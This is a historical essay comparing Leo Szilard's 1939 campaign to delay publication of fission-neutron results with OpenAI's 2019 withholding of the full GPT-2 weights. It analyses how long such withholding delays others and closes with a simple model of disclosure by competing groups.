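# Attempts to withhold or delay publication of research by people who warned of its dangers

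## What is withheld, and what counts as a delay

Scientists who feared what others might do with a discovery have sometimes tried to keep all or part of it out of print. In the spring of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and Europe to stop publishing results on neutrons from the splitting of uranium, fearing that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the episode from letters and interviews. Eighty years later *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a program from the AI laboratory OpenAI that continues whatever text a user types. Szilard wanted the results kept from outsiders entirely, whereas OpenAI described its program in a technical paper and withheld only the full version, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. Both cases,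 and similar ones since, raise the question of whether restraint slowed development or mainly drew attention to what was possible.

In this report, enabling research means a result, method, measurement or trained model that lets others build a capability they could not build before. A warner is a person or organisation that says a technology is dangerous. Most of the warners here also worked on the technology. Szilard had been looking for a way to release nuclear energy since 1933, and OpenAI built the model it worried about. Withholding means choosing not to publish or release all or part of something, either temporarily or permanently. The delay is the time between when others would have had the result through publication and when they got it some other way.

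The attention effect is the change in other people's efforts when they learn that someone is withholding something. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, explained why it might be large. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so anything that marks out a promising one saves work. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. If OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 with the same announcement, the publicity would probably still have led some laboratories to train large language models. Only the extra effort that the refusal provoked belongs to the attention effect, though in practice it is hard to separate from the effect of publicity. Some of the attention may also be useful. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, pointed out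 that technology platforms may need some public alarm before they invest in tools to detect cloned voices.

### Fission, neutrons and moderators

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission leads on average to *k* new ones, a single fission becomes *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, about eighty generations can use up the roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily. Complete fission of that kilogram would release about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, according to Smyth's chapter *Statement Of The Problem* in the American government's official 1945 account.

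Not every secondary neutron splits another nucleus. It may escape from the uranium, an impurity may absorb it, or a uranium nucleus may absorb it without splitting. A chain reaction continues only if fission releases enough neutrons to make up for these losses, which is why physicists in 1939 cared so much about the exact number. The true average is about 2.5 per fission. One must cause the next fission, so a reactor can lose 1.5. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University first estimated about two, which left only one to lose and made a chain reaction look barely possible. A Paris group under Frédéric Joliot estimated between three and four, which made a chain reaction look much more likely.

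A bigger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because they escape through the surface but cause fission throughout the volume. Losses to absorption are harder to reduce. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Slow neutrons are the best at splitting uranium-235, but fission neutrons start out fast, and as they slow down they pass through a range of speeds at which uranium-238 tends to absorb them. A moderator is a material, such as carbon or heavy water, that slows neutrons so that a reactor using natural uranium can run. The neutrons lose speed by bouncing off light nuclei in the moderator, away from the uranium, and meet uranium again once they are slow.

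A good moderator must be light and absorb very few neutrons, which rules out lithium and boron. Heavy water was an obvious candidate, but in 1940 the only large-scale source was a single plant in Norway. American industry produced many hundreds of tons of graphite, a form of carbon, every year, so it mattered a great deal whether pure carbon absorbed few enough neutrons.

A bomb needs no moderator, but it does need a very fast reaction in nearly pure uranium-235 or in plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Reactors became militarily important because chemists can separate plutonium from uranium. Uranium-235 is very difficult to separate from uranium-238 because the two are chemically identical.

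### Code, data, computing power and weights

GPT-2 is a neural network, a web of simple mathematical units joined by connections of varying strength. To make such a model, researchers need code to define and train the network, data to train it on, and computing power. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. At each step, the training code compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the connections to make that word more likely. The final connection strengths, 1.5 billion numbers in the full GPT-2, are called the weights.

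In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane described sharing a model as uploading a file of code that defines the network's structure and a very long list of numbers. Anyone with both can run the model without repeating the training. Someone with only the code and the training data must still pay to train it, which for large models can take many weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. Shevlane cited an estimate of about $5 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020.

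A group that knows how to build a nuclear reactor still needs tons of pure uranium and graphite. An AI model's weights are the finished product, and they can be copied like any other file. Shevlane remarked that AI systems spread around the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because researchers release them as scientific findings even though strangers can immediately use them as working machines.

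### Four things that can be kept back

No single discovery showed how to build an atomic bomb. Weart's partial list of the bomb's "secrets" has nine entries. Five appeared in journals between 1934 and 1939, and the other four went unpublished in 1939 and 1940. The entries are of different kinds, as are the things an AI laboratory can release or withhold.

The simplest thing a researcher can withhold is the fact that something works. In March 1939, that fact was that fission releases neutrons at all. A single sentence can reveal it, and Bostrom observed that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. OpenAI did not try to hide that GPT-2 worked, and published samples of the model's writing with the announcement.

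People who warn of a danger can also withhold the method. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton had a paper ready predicting that uranium-238 would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him to delay it. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. OpenAI published much of its method, including the network's size, the training task and even the rule for choosing web pages (links that Reddit users had posted and that had earned at least three "karma" points), but it withheld the training code and the dataset.

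When a key measurement is withheld, other researchers may already know the question and lack only the number. A rival then has to repeat a difficult experiment and may get it wrong without knowing. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and Fermi kept the figure secret at the request of a senior Columbia colleague. The closest equivalent for GPT-2 was its test scores, which OpenAI published. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 raised the record from 63.7 to 70.7 per cent. GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, so competitors could get some idea from the scores of how much size alone improved performance.

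Last comes the finished artefact, which for GPT-2 meant the weights.

These categories overlap. A count of secondary neutrons is a measurement, but a count well above one is also close to proof that a chain reaction can work. Pieces that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together, which Ovadya and Whittlestone called the composition problem. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published the first step of the route that Turner had predicted. They had not seen its connection with fission.

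What to withhold depends on whom the warner hopes to stop. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Withholding a model's weights stops people who can run a model but could not train one, though it does much less against a well-equipped laboratory that already has the method. OpenAI was worried about mass-produced spam and propaganda, so withholding the weights made sense. Szilard was worried about Germany, where chemists had just discovered fission, so only keeping facts, methods and measurements secret could be of any use. Even when withholding the tools is enough at first, it may become less effective over time because, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, a paper without usable tools often prompts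 others to make them.

People who withhold research they consider dangerous also choose when to release it and to whom. For timing, Ovadya and Whittlestone listed fixed dates, periodic reviews and waiting for an outside event, such as someone else reproducing the work. The audience might be the public, approved applicants or a circle of trusted research groups. Szilard's 1939 plan included several of these options. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until the danger had passed. Cooperating laboratories would receive the manuscripts in the meantime.

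### Other kinds of silence

Most company secrets have nothing to do with danger. Bostrom classed them under intellectual property, where the firm fears that a competitor will grow stronger at its expense. Google and Facebook, for instance, have in-house datasets that their researchers use without sharing. One way to tell commercial secrecy from secrecy motivated by danger is to look at how the holder treats competitors. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss their findings privately, even though they were racing him to the next result. A firm guarding a trade secret would not offer to discuss it with its rivals. Scientists have their own version of commercial secrecy when they hold back a result until it is ready so that nobody beats them to the next one.

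Military classification relies on the power of the state, but American physicists censored themselves in 1940 without it. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to a committee of scientists, which advised on whether to print them. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, stressed that the arrangement was "a purely voluntary one". This distinction can also be unclear, since someone who warns of a danger may ask a government to withhold the research. In the 1930s Szilard patented his early ideas on chain reactions and persuaded the British government to declare the patent secret.

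A pause in research differs from withholding publication because it leaves no result to withhold. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguished choosing what to study from choosing what to release, and thought the first might matter more. Neither Szilard nor OpenAI stopped work. Szilard was measuring secondary neutrons himself in the same weeks he campaigned for silence about them. Withholding results while continuing the work can widen the warner's lead, because it holds back only other people.

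Motives for withholding or publishing research are hard to judge. British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent. Joliot's group disliked secrecy on principle when it decided to publish, but it also needed funds to develop nuclear power, and being first would help to raise them. OpenAI later let customers use GPT-3 over the internet without giving them the weights, which Shevlane described as both an attempt to earn money and an experiment in preventing misuse. Mixed motives do not change how long a result stays unavailable, but they may well affect whether others agree to withhold their own results, since a competitor who suspects a commercial trick has little reason to keep quiet.

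### Why the calendar does not give the delay

The time from the decision to withhold until the warner publishes measures how long the warner stayed silent, which can differ from how long others were delayed. Suppose a laboratory withholds a model for nine months, but in the fourth month a rival trains an equally good one and posts it online. The public has waited four months. A rival that already had such a model when the withholding began would not have waited at all. Now suppose the rival started work only because it heard about the withholding, and would otherwise have taken a year to produce its model. If the laboratory had withheld its model quietly and still released it at nine months, the public would have waited the full nine months, so the publicity shortened the delay by five months.

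Whether withholding a paper delays anything depends on what other groups would have done anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe used the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where a would-be attacker gets the knowledge even though a particular piece of work was not published. The attacker might discover it independently, learn it from other attackers, or read it in another group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore that last possibility when deciding whether to publish, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule for that decision, because if every group reasons that another will publish soon, nobody holds anything back. But anyone estimating a delay afterwards has to count other groups' papers, since a rival's paper ends the delay whether or not it should have been published.

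Researchers can badly misjudge what their rivals are working on. In February 1939 Fermi wrote to Joliot that he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was studying uranium fission. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then running experiments that could detect the secondary neutrons. If both had kept quiet, the secret might have lasted longer than either expected. When OpenAI made its decision about GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

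A delayed result does not always delay a weapon or product. Up to 1940 the United States had produced no more than a few grams of uranium metal, of doubtful purity. If a programme must wait two years for pure uranium, receiving a measurement one year late does not delay it unless it needs the measurement sooner. But a programme that gets the measurement wrong may choose a scarce moderator when a plentiful one would have worked, and lose far more time than it would have taken to repeat the experiment.

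## Szilard's attempt in 1939 and Joliot's refusal

Szilard planned to keep nuclear results from dangerous governments several years before there were any. In the autumn of 1933, waiting at a traffic light in London, he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He had recently read *The World Set Free*, a novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs destroying the world's major cities, so he thought of weapons from the start. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the laws of such a reaction, including the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep one going. Patents normally become public, and Szilard recalled in *England 1933*, a transcript of his taped reminiscences, that he could keep this one secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave it to the British Admiralty.

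The patent covered only Szilard's own ideas. To control other people's experiments he needed their agreement, and in 1935 he proposed one in a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Under his proposal, physicists who obtained dangerous results would share them only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He wrote that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

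Weart recounts that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. They thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found scientific secrecy alien. Even scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries believed secrecy would corrupt science by preventing open criticism. Patrick Blackett, whom Szilard would approach again in 1939, told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps he would in Russia.

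By the end of 1938 Szilard had almost given up. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton, and wrote that it revived "all the hopes and fears" he had felt in 1934 and 1935 (quoted in the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*). On 26 January he cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent after all. He confirmed this by letter on 2 February, the same day he wrote to Joliot in Paris.

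### A letter about a cable

Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, so Szilard needed his support first. But Szilard was in bed with a fever for a week or more, and by the time he recovered Fermi had already talked about neutrons and chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that these things ought to stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that they might die of it. According to Szilard in *The Intellectual Migration*, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

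At about this time a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans Halban, a physicist in Joliot's laboratory, to his colleague George Placzek. It contained the words "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET", and Szilard concluded that Joliot was already working on fission and keeping quiet about it. Weart found that Szilard had misunderstood, because Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, after Placzek had left Paris. But the telegram helped persuade Szilard to write.

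Szilard's letter to Joliot of 2 February survives in their correspondence. Szilard explained that he was writing only because of "the remote possibility" that he would have to send a cable in some weeks, which the letter would help Joliot to understand. He warned that if uranium released more than one neutron when it split, a chain reaction would be possible and might lead to bombs. Some physicists in New York had been discussing whether to keep the subject out of scientific journals and whether to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but they had reached no conclusion. Szilard would cable if they did. Fermi was running experiments and might be the first to get reliable results, though Szilard would be glad to hear if Joliot got them first. If Joliot himself decided that some things should stay unpublished, the Americans would take his opinion very seriously.

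In this letter, Szilard did not ask Joliot to withhold anything, though he later remembered that he had. In reminiscences that his wife taped some twenty years later, while visitors interviewed him, he said he had told Joliot that physicists should discuss these matters privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. An undated note in his file likewise describes the letter as a suggestion that Joliot help keep any positive results secret. The French team's silence looks less like a snub given that Szilard had made no clear request and had told them to expect a cable, which never came. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the team, later testified that they thought Szilard had probably abandoned the idea, and that they "simply published."

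On 4 February Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He described his own work on fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee scientist, but did not mention secrecy. Within a few days, Joliot had learned from two people that Fermi, a Nobel laureate in New York, was after the same result, and nothing in Fermi's letter suggested that he would hold it back. Szilard's warning may therefore have drawn attention to the research by telling a competitor how close the race was.

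But it probably did not start the French experiments. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, recorded in 1964, Kowarski recalled that Joliot received Hahn and Strassmann's paper on 16 January and concluded at once that the splitting nucleus must release free neutrons. By the end of the month, while Halban was away, Joliot and Kowarski were planning how to detect them.

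The neutrons released by fission were hard to detect because the experimenter needs neutrons to split the uranium, and these drown out the few that fission releases. Halban counted carefully and looked for a surplus when uranium was present. Kowarski preferred to bombard uranium with slow neutrons and use a detector that responded only to fast ones. In New York, Szilard and Walter Zinn independently chose the same method as Kowarski. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium and placed it inside a block of beryllium, which then gave off slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons had to come from the uranium. Once the equipment was ready, the experiment took one afternoon, on 3 March. Kowarski recalled that Halban's experiment gave its result eight days before Fermi's, and that his own gave its result eight days after Fermi's.

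### Two papers held back

On 15 March, as the Columbia physicists were finishing their papers, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. The next day the physicists sent two short reports to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. One was by Fermi, Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein. In the other, *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, Szilard and Zinn (1939) reasoned that the two fragments of a uranium nucleus have far too many neutrons to be stable and might emit some immediately, perhaps more than one per fission.

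Three days later Szilard met Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, in Washington. Szilard and Teller wanted to withhold the papers. The idea repelled Fermi, who thought publication was basic to scientific morality. After a long argument he said that this was a democracy and that he would go along with the majority if it was against publishing. He agreed to have the *Physical Review* delay both papers indefinitely.

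Only three people voted, and a vote at Columbia would have gone the other way. Rabi warned Szilard that he was the only one in the group there who wanted secrecy, and that this would make his position difficult and eventually impossible. Fermi was generous to concede, but the result depended on who voted, and he had good reason to reopen the question as soon as circumstances changed.

While the three were still in Washington, they learned that Halban, Joliot and Kowarski had reported in the British journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The note appeared in the issue of 18 March. Szilard had been about to send Joliot the promised cable. Fermi now said they should publish everything, since no secret was left.

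Szilard disagreed. The French had shown that fission releases some neutrons, but they had not yet published how many, which was the crucial number. He also argued that if Columbia kept silent, Joliot "would have to come around", because the physicists there could read his results but he could not read theirs. This would have worked only if Joliot needed the American results. The Paris group was about to measure the number itself and was slightly ahead, so it had little to lose by going on alone.

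Fermi was not persuaded, but he agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who hesitated for some weeks. In March Pegram also put Fermi in touch with the US Navy, which asked only that the physicists keep it informed. After the meeting a Navy adviser telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. Smyth thought American-born physicists were so unused to military applications that they hardly realised what they needed to do, and that this left the early efforts to a few foreigners. Smyth counted Fermi among those who worked for restriction, but Szilard's and Weart's accounts both show that Fermi went along reluctantly.

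### The telegrams of 31 March

Szilard and his friends did not wait for Pegram. Szilard drafted a telegram to Halban with Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist then at Princeton, who signed it because he was a close friend of Halban's. Weisskopf later called the effort "a hopeless thing" that they still felt they had to try.

In the telegram, dated 31 March, Weisskopf asked Halban to tell Joliot that American physicists had sent papers on the same subject to the *Physical Review* before the French note came out. They had agreed to delay publication for the reasons in Szilard's letter of 2 February, and Weisskopf asked whether Joliot would do the same until further notice. Under the proposed scheme, physicists would send papers to journals, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts, but printing would wait until it was certain "that no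 harmful consequences to be feared". The scheme was an enlarged version of Szilard's proposal of 1935.

Lodging the papers dealt with the objection that scientists who kept quiet would lose credit to those who did not. Exchanging manuscripts let the work continue, since the people most able to use a result would still see it. But the telegram was brief, and it did not specify who would decide when the danger had passed, when the question would be reviewed, how a laboratory could join, or what would happen if one broke the agreement. Each author had to trust people in three other countries whom he might know only by reputation.

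Weisskopf also cabled Blackett in Manchester to ask whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* would cooperate. He gave as the reason a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge, asking him to support Blackett. Wigner said the matter was rather urgent because American scientists were willing to cooperate but realised they might suffer if others published and they did not.

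The British answered quickly. On 3 April Blackett cabled that he expected cooperation and was waiting for a letter with details. The British physicist John Cockcroft also supported the plan. In Washington, Richard Roberts and Merle Tuve at the Carnegie Institution had also seen some neutrons from uranium, and their group promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois already knew the secret. The organisers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office, so he could put other physicists interested in fission neutrons in touch with them.

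Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was visiting the United States and agreed with much less conviction. He doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought it would be difficult or impossible to hide important results from military experts, especially since the subject was already public. Even so, he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing in this field "until you have cabled me about the results and received an answer". Weart found that Bohr apparently did not mail it at once.

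Weart judged that the attempt came "within an inch of success". That is fair if measured by the number of people who had agreed, since only the French were missing. But most of the promises were only days old. Blackett had agreed before seeing the details, and the two British journals had not yet committed. Bohr had doubts, Fermi wanted to publish, and Pegram had not decided. With Joliot in it, the agreement might well have held for a few months, though it is hard to be confident that it would have survived the first important result someone wanted to publish.

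### Why the French published

Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised, and they had just learned that a news agency, Science Service, had told the American press about Roberts's work on 24 February. Szilard answered on Weisskopf's behalf the next day. He explained that Roberts had found only delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether Joliot was willing to delay his papers or thought that everyone should now publish everything. Joliot cabled back, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

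Szilard then told Joliot by cable that, after his reply, Columbia would publish the two papers it had held back. The cable's wording is useful because Szilard later gave two explanations for why the attempt to withhold publication failed. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft of his recollections, he said it failed when Joliot published and declined to cooperate. In the taped version, he said Pegram had acted on a mistaken conclusion by Rabi, who had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments, and concluded that the secret was out. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

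The two explanations are compatible, but the cable suggests that Joliot's answer settled the matter. Weart adds that Pegram did not know how many people Szilard's friends had won over and thought any attempt at secrecy hopeless. The story about Goldhaber also shows a weakness in the plan, since anyone who did not know about the arrangement could mistake a result shared privately among trusted colleagues for one that had leaked.

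Joliot explained his refusal in a letter of 19 April. He said the request had embarrassed him because he was certainly one of the first to understand Szilard's concerns. His only reasons for refusing, he wrote, were that groups Szilard had not contacted were also working on the question, and that scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad were already explaining how fission might release energy. He agreed with the principle of an understanding, but it would be effective only if it included every laboratory that might take up the work, since withholding papers would be useless if even one laboratory published.

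Joliot's colleagues also recalled later that his dislike of secrecy came from a strong belief in the international fellowship of scientists. Halban and Kowarski remembered doubting that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. As far as they could tell, two Central European refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were behind it. Weart thought the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. By 31 March Fermi had accepted a delay and Bohr was prepared to go along, yet Weisskopf's telegram to Halban mentioned neither of them. The only letter Joliot had from Fermi gave him every reason to think that Fermi would publish first. A short message from Fermi or Bohr would have taken little effort, and of all the things Szilard's group might have done differently, it seems the most likely to have changed Joliot's answer.

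Joliot's group also strongly wanted to be first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview*, recorded in 2018, the historian said that Joliot and his wife, Irène Curie, had come very close to discovering both the neutron and the positron, but others were first to explain what the couple had seen. When they finally discovered artificial radioactivity, for which they won the Nobel Prize, Joliot danced around the room because this time they were not too late. Money mattered too. French science had struggled for funds through the Depression, and Joliot had spent several years building expensive laboratories. Now his group wanted to develop nuclear power. Kowarski recalled that Joliot went to Brussels to see Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, and that they reached some early agreements about future industrial work. Withholding its best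 result would have made it harder for the group to attract such partners.

Under Szilard's plan, a paper lodged with a journal would show who had been first once the danger was over, but it would not help a laboratory that had to raise money that summer. When Szilard raised secrecy with an American government committee later in 1939, he suggested a special fund to top up the salaries of young physicists who gave up publication, but he had nothing similar to offer the French in April.

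The Science Service story did more harm than Szilard seems to have realised. Robert Potter, a science writer in touch with the Columbia physicists, wrote the February release under a headline about an explosive chain reaction. He noted that the neutrons Roberts had found might be too few to sustain one. They were too few, and they came from the radioactive fragments seconds after fission. But on 16 March Science Service wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the work in Washington, which made the French look as if they had come second with a result they had published first. Weart thought it very likely that the French saw this report. Szilard's reply corrected the physics but did not answer their broader point that American newspapers were already writing about chain reactions and explosions.

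Halban, Joliot and Kowarski also expected leaks. Laboratories in four countries would have circulated manuscripts, and the French thought some copies would probably reach Germany or the Soviet Union. Szilard did not address this reasonable worry in his cables. He could have replied that a leaked manuscript would reach fewer people than an issue of *Nature*, and reach them later. But the French also believed that German and Soviet physicists surely already knew how important a chain reaction would be.

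Finally, they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, and they were right that nobody would build one. They had not considered separating a large amount of uranium-235, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium. Industrial power seemed much closer to them. In the second part of his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kowarski recalled that the three used to joke about whether they would get the physics or the chemistry Nobel first. Somebody would then suggest the Peace Prize, because their work would make war impossible.

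Szilard answered this as he had answered Fermi in January, by saying that the cautious course was to assume the thing would work. In hindsight, his argument about the bomb was the better one, because it did not depend on knowing how anyone would build it. If there was a one in ten chance of a decisive weapon, delaying publication by a few months was a small sacrifice. But the French were more convincing on whether the agreement would hold. Their doubts were sensible given what they could see in Paris.

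In the official American account of 1945, Smyth gave only a small part of this. He wrote that Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined. That may well have been Roberts's letter, and the French reply did mention his work. But Joliot's letter shows that he was also thinking about the press and about laboratories outside the agreement, and correcting one lapse would not have removed those concerns.

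After the refusal, Szilard still thought physicists might restrict publication later. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that he very much regretted the lack of a "universally accepted policy" on publication, but that, as far as he could see, physicists had not yet raised "the really dangerous questions". If necessary, they might later stop certain types of publication as "a sort of second line of defense". He then turned to governments, and in August he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium.

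### The April paper and the official programmes

On 7 April, the day of the last cables, Halban, Joliot and Kowarski sent *Nature* their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. *Nature* published it on 22 April. The two Columbia papers had come out a week earlier, in the *Physical Review* of 15 April, so the Americans had held them for a month at most. The delay kept very little secret, because the French note of 18 March had already reported the main finding. Szilard did get the private exchange of manuscripts he had wanted, although without the secrecy. He sent Joliot his note on neutrons on 7 April, and Joliot replied with the text of the new French paper.

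Joliot had declined to withhold the more alarming of the two estimates. The French figure of between three and four neutrons per fission was well above both Columbia's estimate of about two and the true average of about 2.5.

According to Weart, the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some of them went to their governments. In Britain, George P. Thomson decided to warn the authorities and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office at the same time. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences about uranium at around this time, though Weart said only that the French work may have played a part. He concluded that publication had set off official research programmes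 in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union, and that Szilard's effort had "failed disastrously".

Some of this might have happened anyway, because the general idea was not new. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traced forty years of public speculation about atomic energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might only need a suitable detonator. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939), published in *Nature* on 11 February, explained how fission released energy. Badash and colleagues found that by 1939 it was common knowledge that fission had brought a bomb closer. Nuclear physicists still thought a bomb was so distant that only the next generation would build one, if anyone did.

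This background makes the French paper look more important, though, because physicists had known about the idea of a bomb for years without writing to war ministries about it. The approaches to governments that Weart described came after the paper's measurement was published. The clearest case is Thomson, whom Szilard had tried and failed to interest in the possibility of a chain reaction earlier in the 1930s. Thomson acted in the spring of 1939, once he had seen a measurement. The two German letters support the same reading. Their writers had not consulted each other but wrote at the same time, which suggests that they were responding to the same news.

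The timing makes it less plausible that Joliot could have prevented these programmes altogether. When Weisskopf's telegram reached Paris, the March note was already in print. Any physicist who read it knew that fission releases neutrons and that the next step was to count them, so Joliot could withhold only the number of neutrons.

Other laboratories could have measured it. The work took skill and a strong neutron source, but Paris and Columbia had independently detected the neutrons within a few weeks. In January, Otto Frisch in Copenhagen and Joliot in Paris had also separately observed the fragments of split uranium. Kowarski recalled that on the day Joliot did so, Bohr was describing Frisch's work to an American audience, and four or five American laboratories repeated the experiment that same day. It was easier for the Americans to copy an experiment they had just heard about than to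 think of it themselves, but by April German and Soviet physicists had heard about the neutrons too.

Joliot's refusal seems most likely to have brought the British and German programmes forward by some months. His agreement would have delayed them longer only if no German physicist who had read the March note had tried to count the neutrons, or if the work had gone so badly that nobody believed the result. That is possible, since the Columbia group's figure was too low and the French group's was too high, but it would have been a matter of luck. The evidence on the Soviet programme is too thin to support even a rough estimate.

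Joliot's decision also affected papers published after April. *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939), published in *Nature* in May, discussed how to control a chain reaction and the danger that concentrated uranium might explode. If the agreement had held, this paper and others like it would have circulated only among the cooperating laboratories, and outsiders would have missed more with each one.

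Some of that open work helped Szilard. By his account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Early in 1940 he received a paper in which Joliot reported tests of uranium in water. From Joliot's figures he worked out that this mixture came very close to sustaining a chain reaction, and that replacing the water with graphite should make it work.

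## How the number of capable groups limits a delay

Joliot told Szilard that withholding papers would be useless if even one laboratory published. The same objection applies whenever several groups are capable of producing the withheld result, meaning that they have the knowledge, equipment and money to do so independently. The result stays secret only until one of them discloses it, however many others keep quiet.

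### The expected wait

Suppose that *n* groups have the result or could produce it, and that each discloses it at a constant rate of *r* per year, independently of the others. After *t* years, a single group is still silent with probability e⁻ʳᵗ and all *n* are still silent with probability e⁻ⁿʳᵗ, so the average wait for the first disclosure is 1/(*nr*) years.

If two groups each disclose at a rate of one result a year, the average wait for the first disclosure is six months. If an announcement that someone is withholding the result draws in four more such groups, the number of groups, *n*, rises to six and the average wait falls to two months. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the disclosure rate, *r*, for a real laboratory.

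When the groups' rates differ, the rates add up. Persuading five of the six to stay silent for good would lengthen the average wait from two months to a year, and persuading the sixth would remove the limit on the delay. Joliot therefore exaggerated a little, since a partial agreement does delay publication, but only until a holdout publishes. In 1939 the holdout was the Paris group, which published its neutron count about three weeks after Weisskopf's telegram.

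The formula assumes that the groups are independent and equally ready to disclose from the first day. But groups often start work at the same time in response to the same news, as they did after Hahn and Strassmann's paper in January 1939, and each then needs some minimum time to do the experiment. If nobody can finish in under three months, adding groups cannot bring the average wait down to two. A group may also hurry because it hears a rival is close, or wait because it respects a warning. If all six groups always acted together, the average wait would be a year again, as it is for a single group. An agreement like Szilard's is an attempt to make groups depend on each other in this way.

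AI research has far more potential disclosers than nuclear physics had in 1939. Shevlane noted that the papers at one major conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. More than half of the papers had only university authors, and universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, whereas a company can block a paper in internal review. Most of these organisations probably never considered copying GPT-2, which would have taken roughly $25,000 to $50,000 of computing. Shevlane estimated that a malicious user had to wait four to seven months to download a comparable model. In the formula, that wait implies a combined rate of about two or three disclosures a year. If all 500 organisations were equally likely to release a model, each would do so about once every two centuries. One case cannot establish a rate, but it seems clear that the delay depended on the few groups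 that were both able and inclined to release a model, and hardly at all on the size of the field.

### The unilateralist's curse

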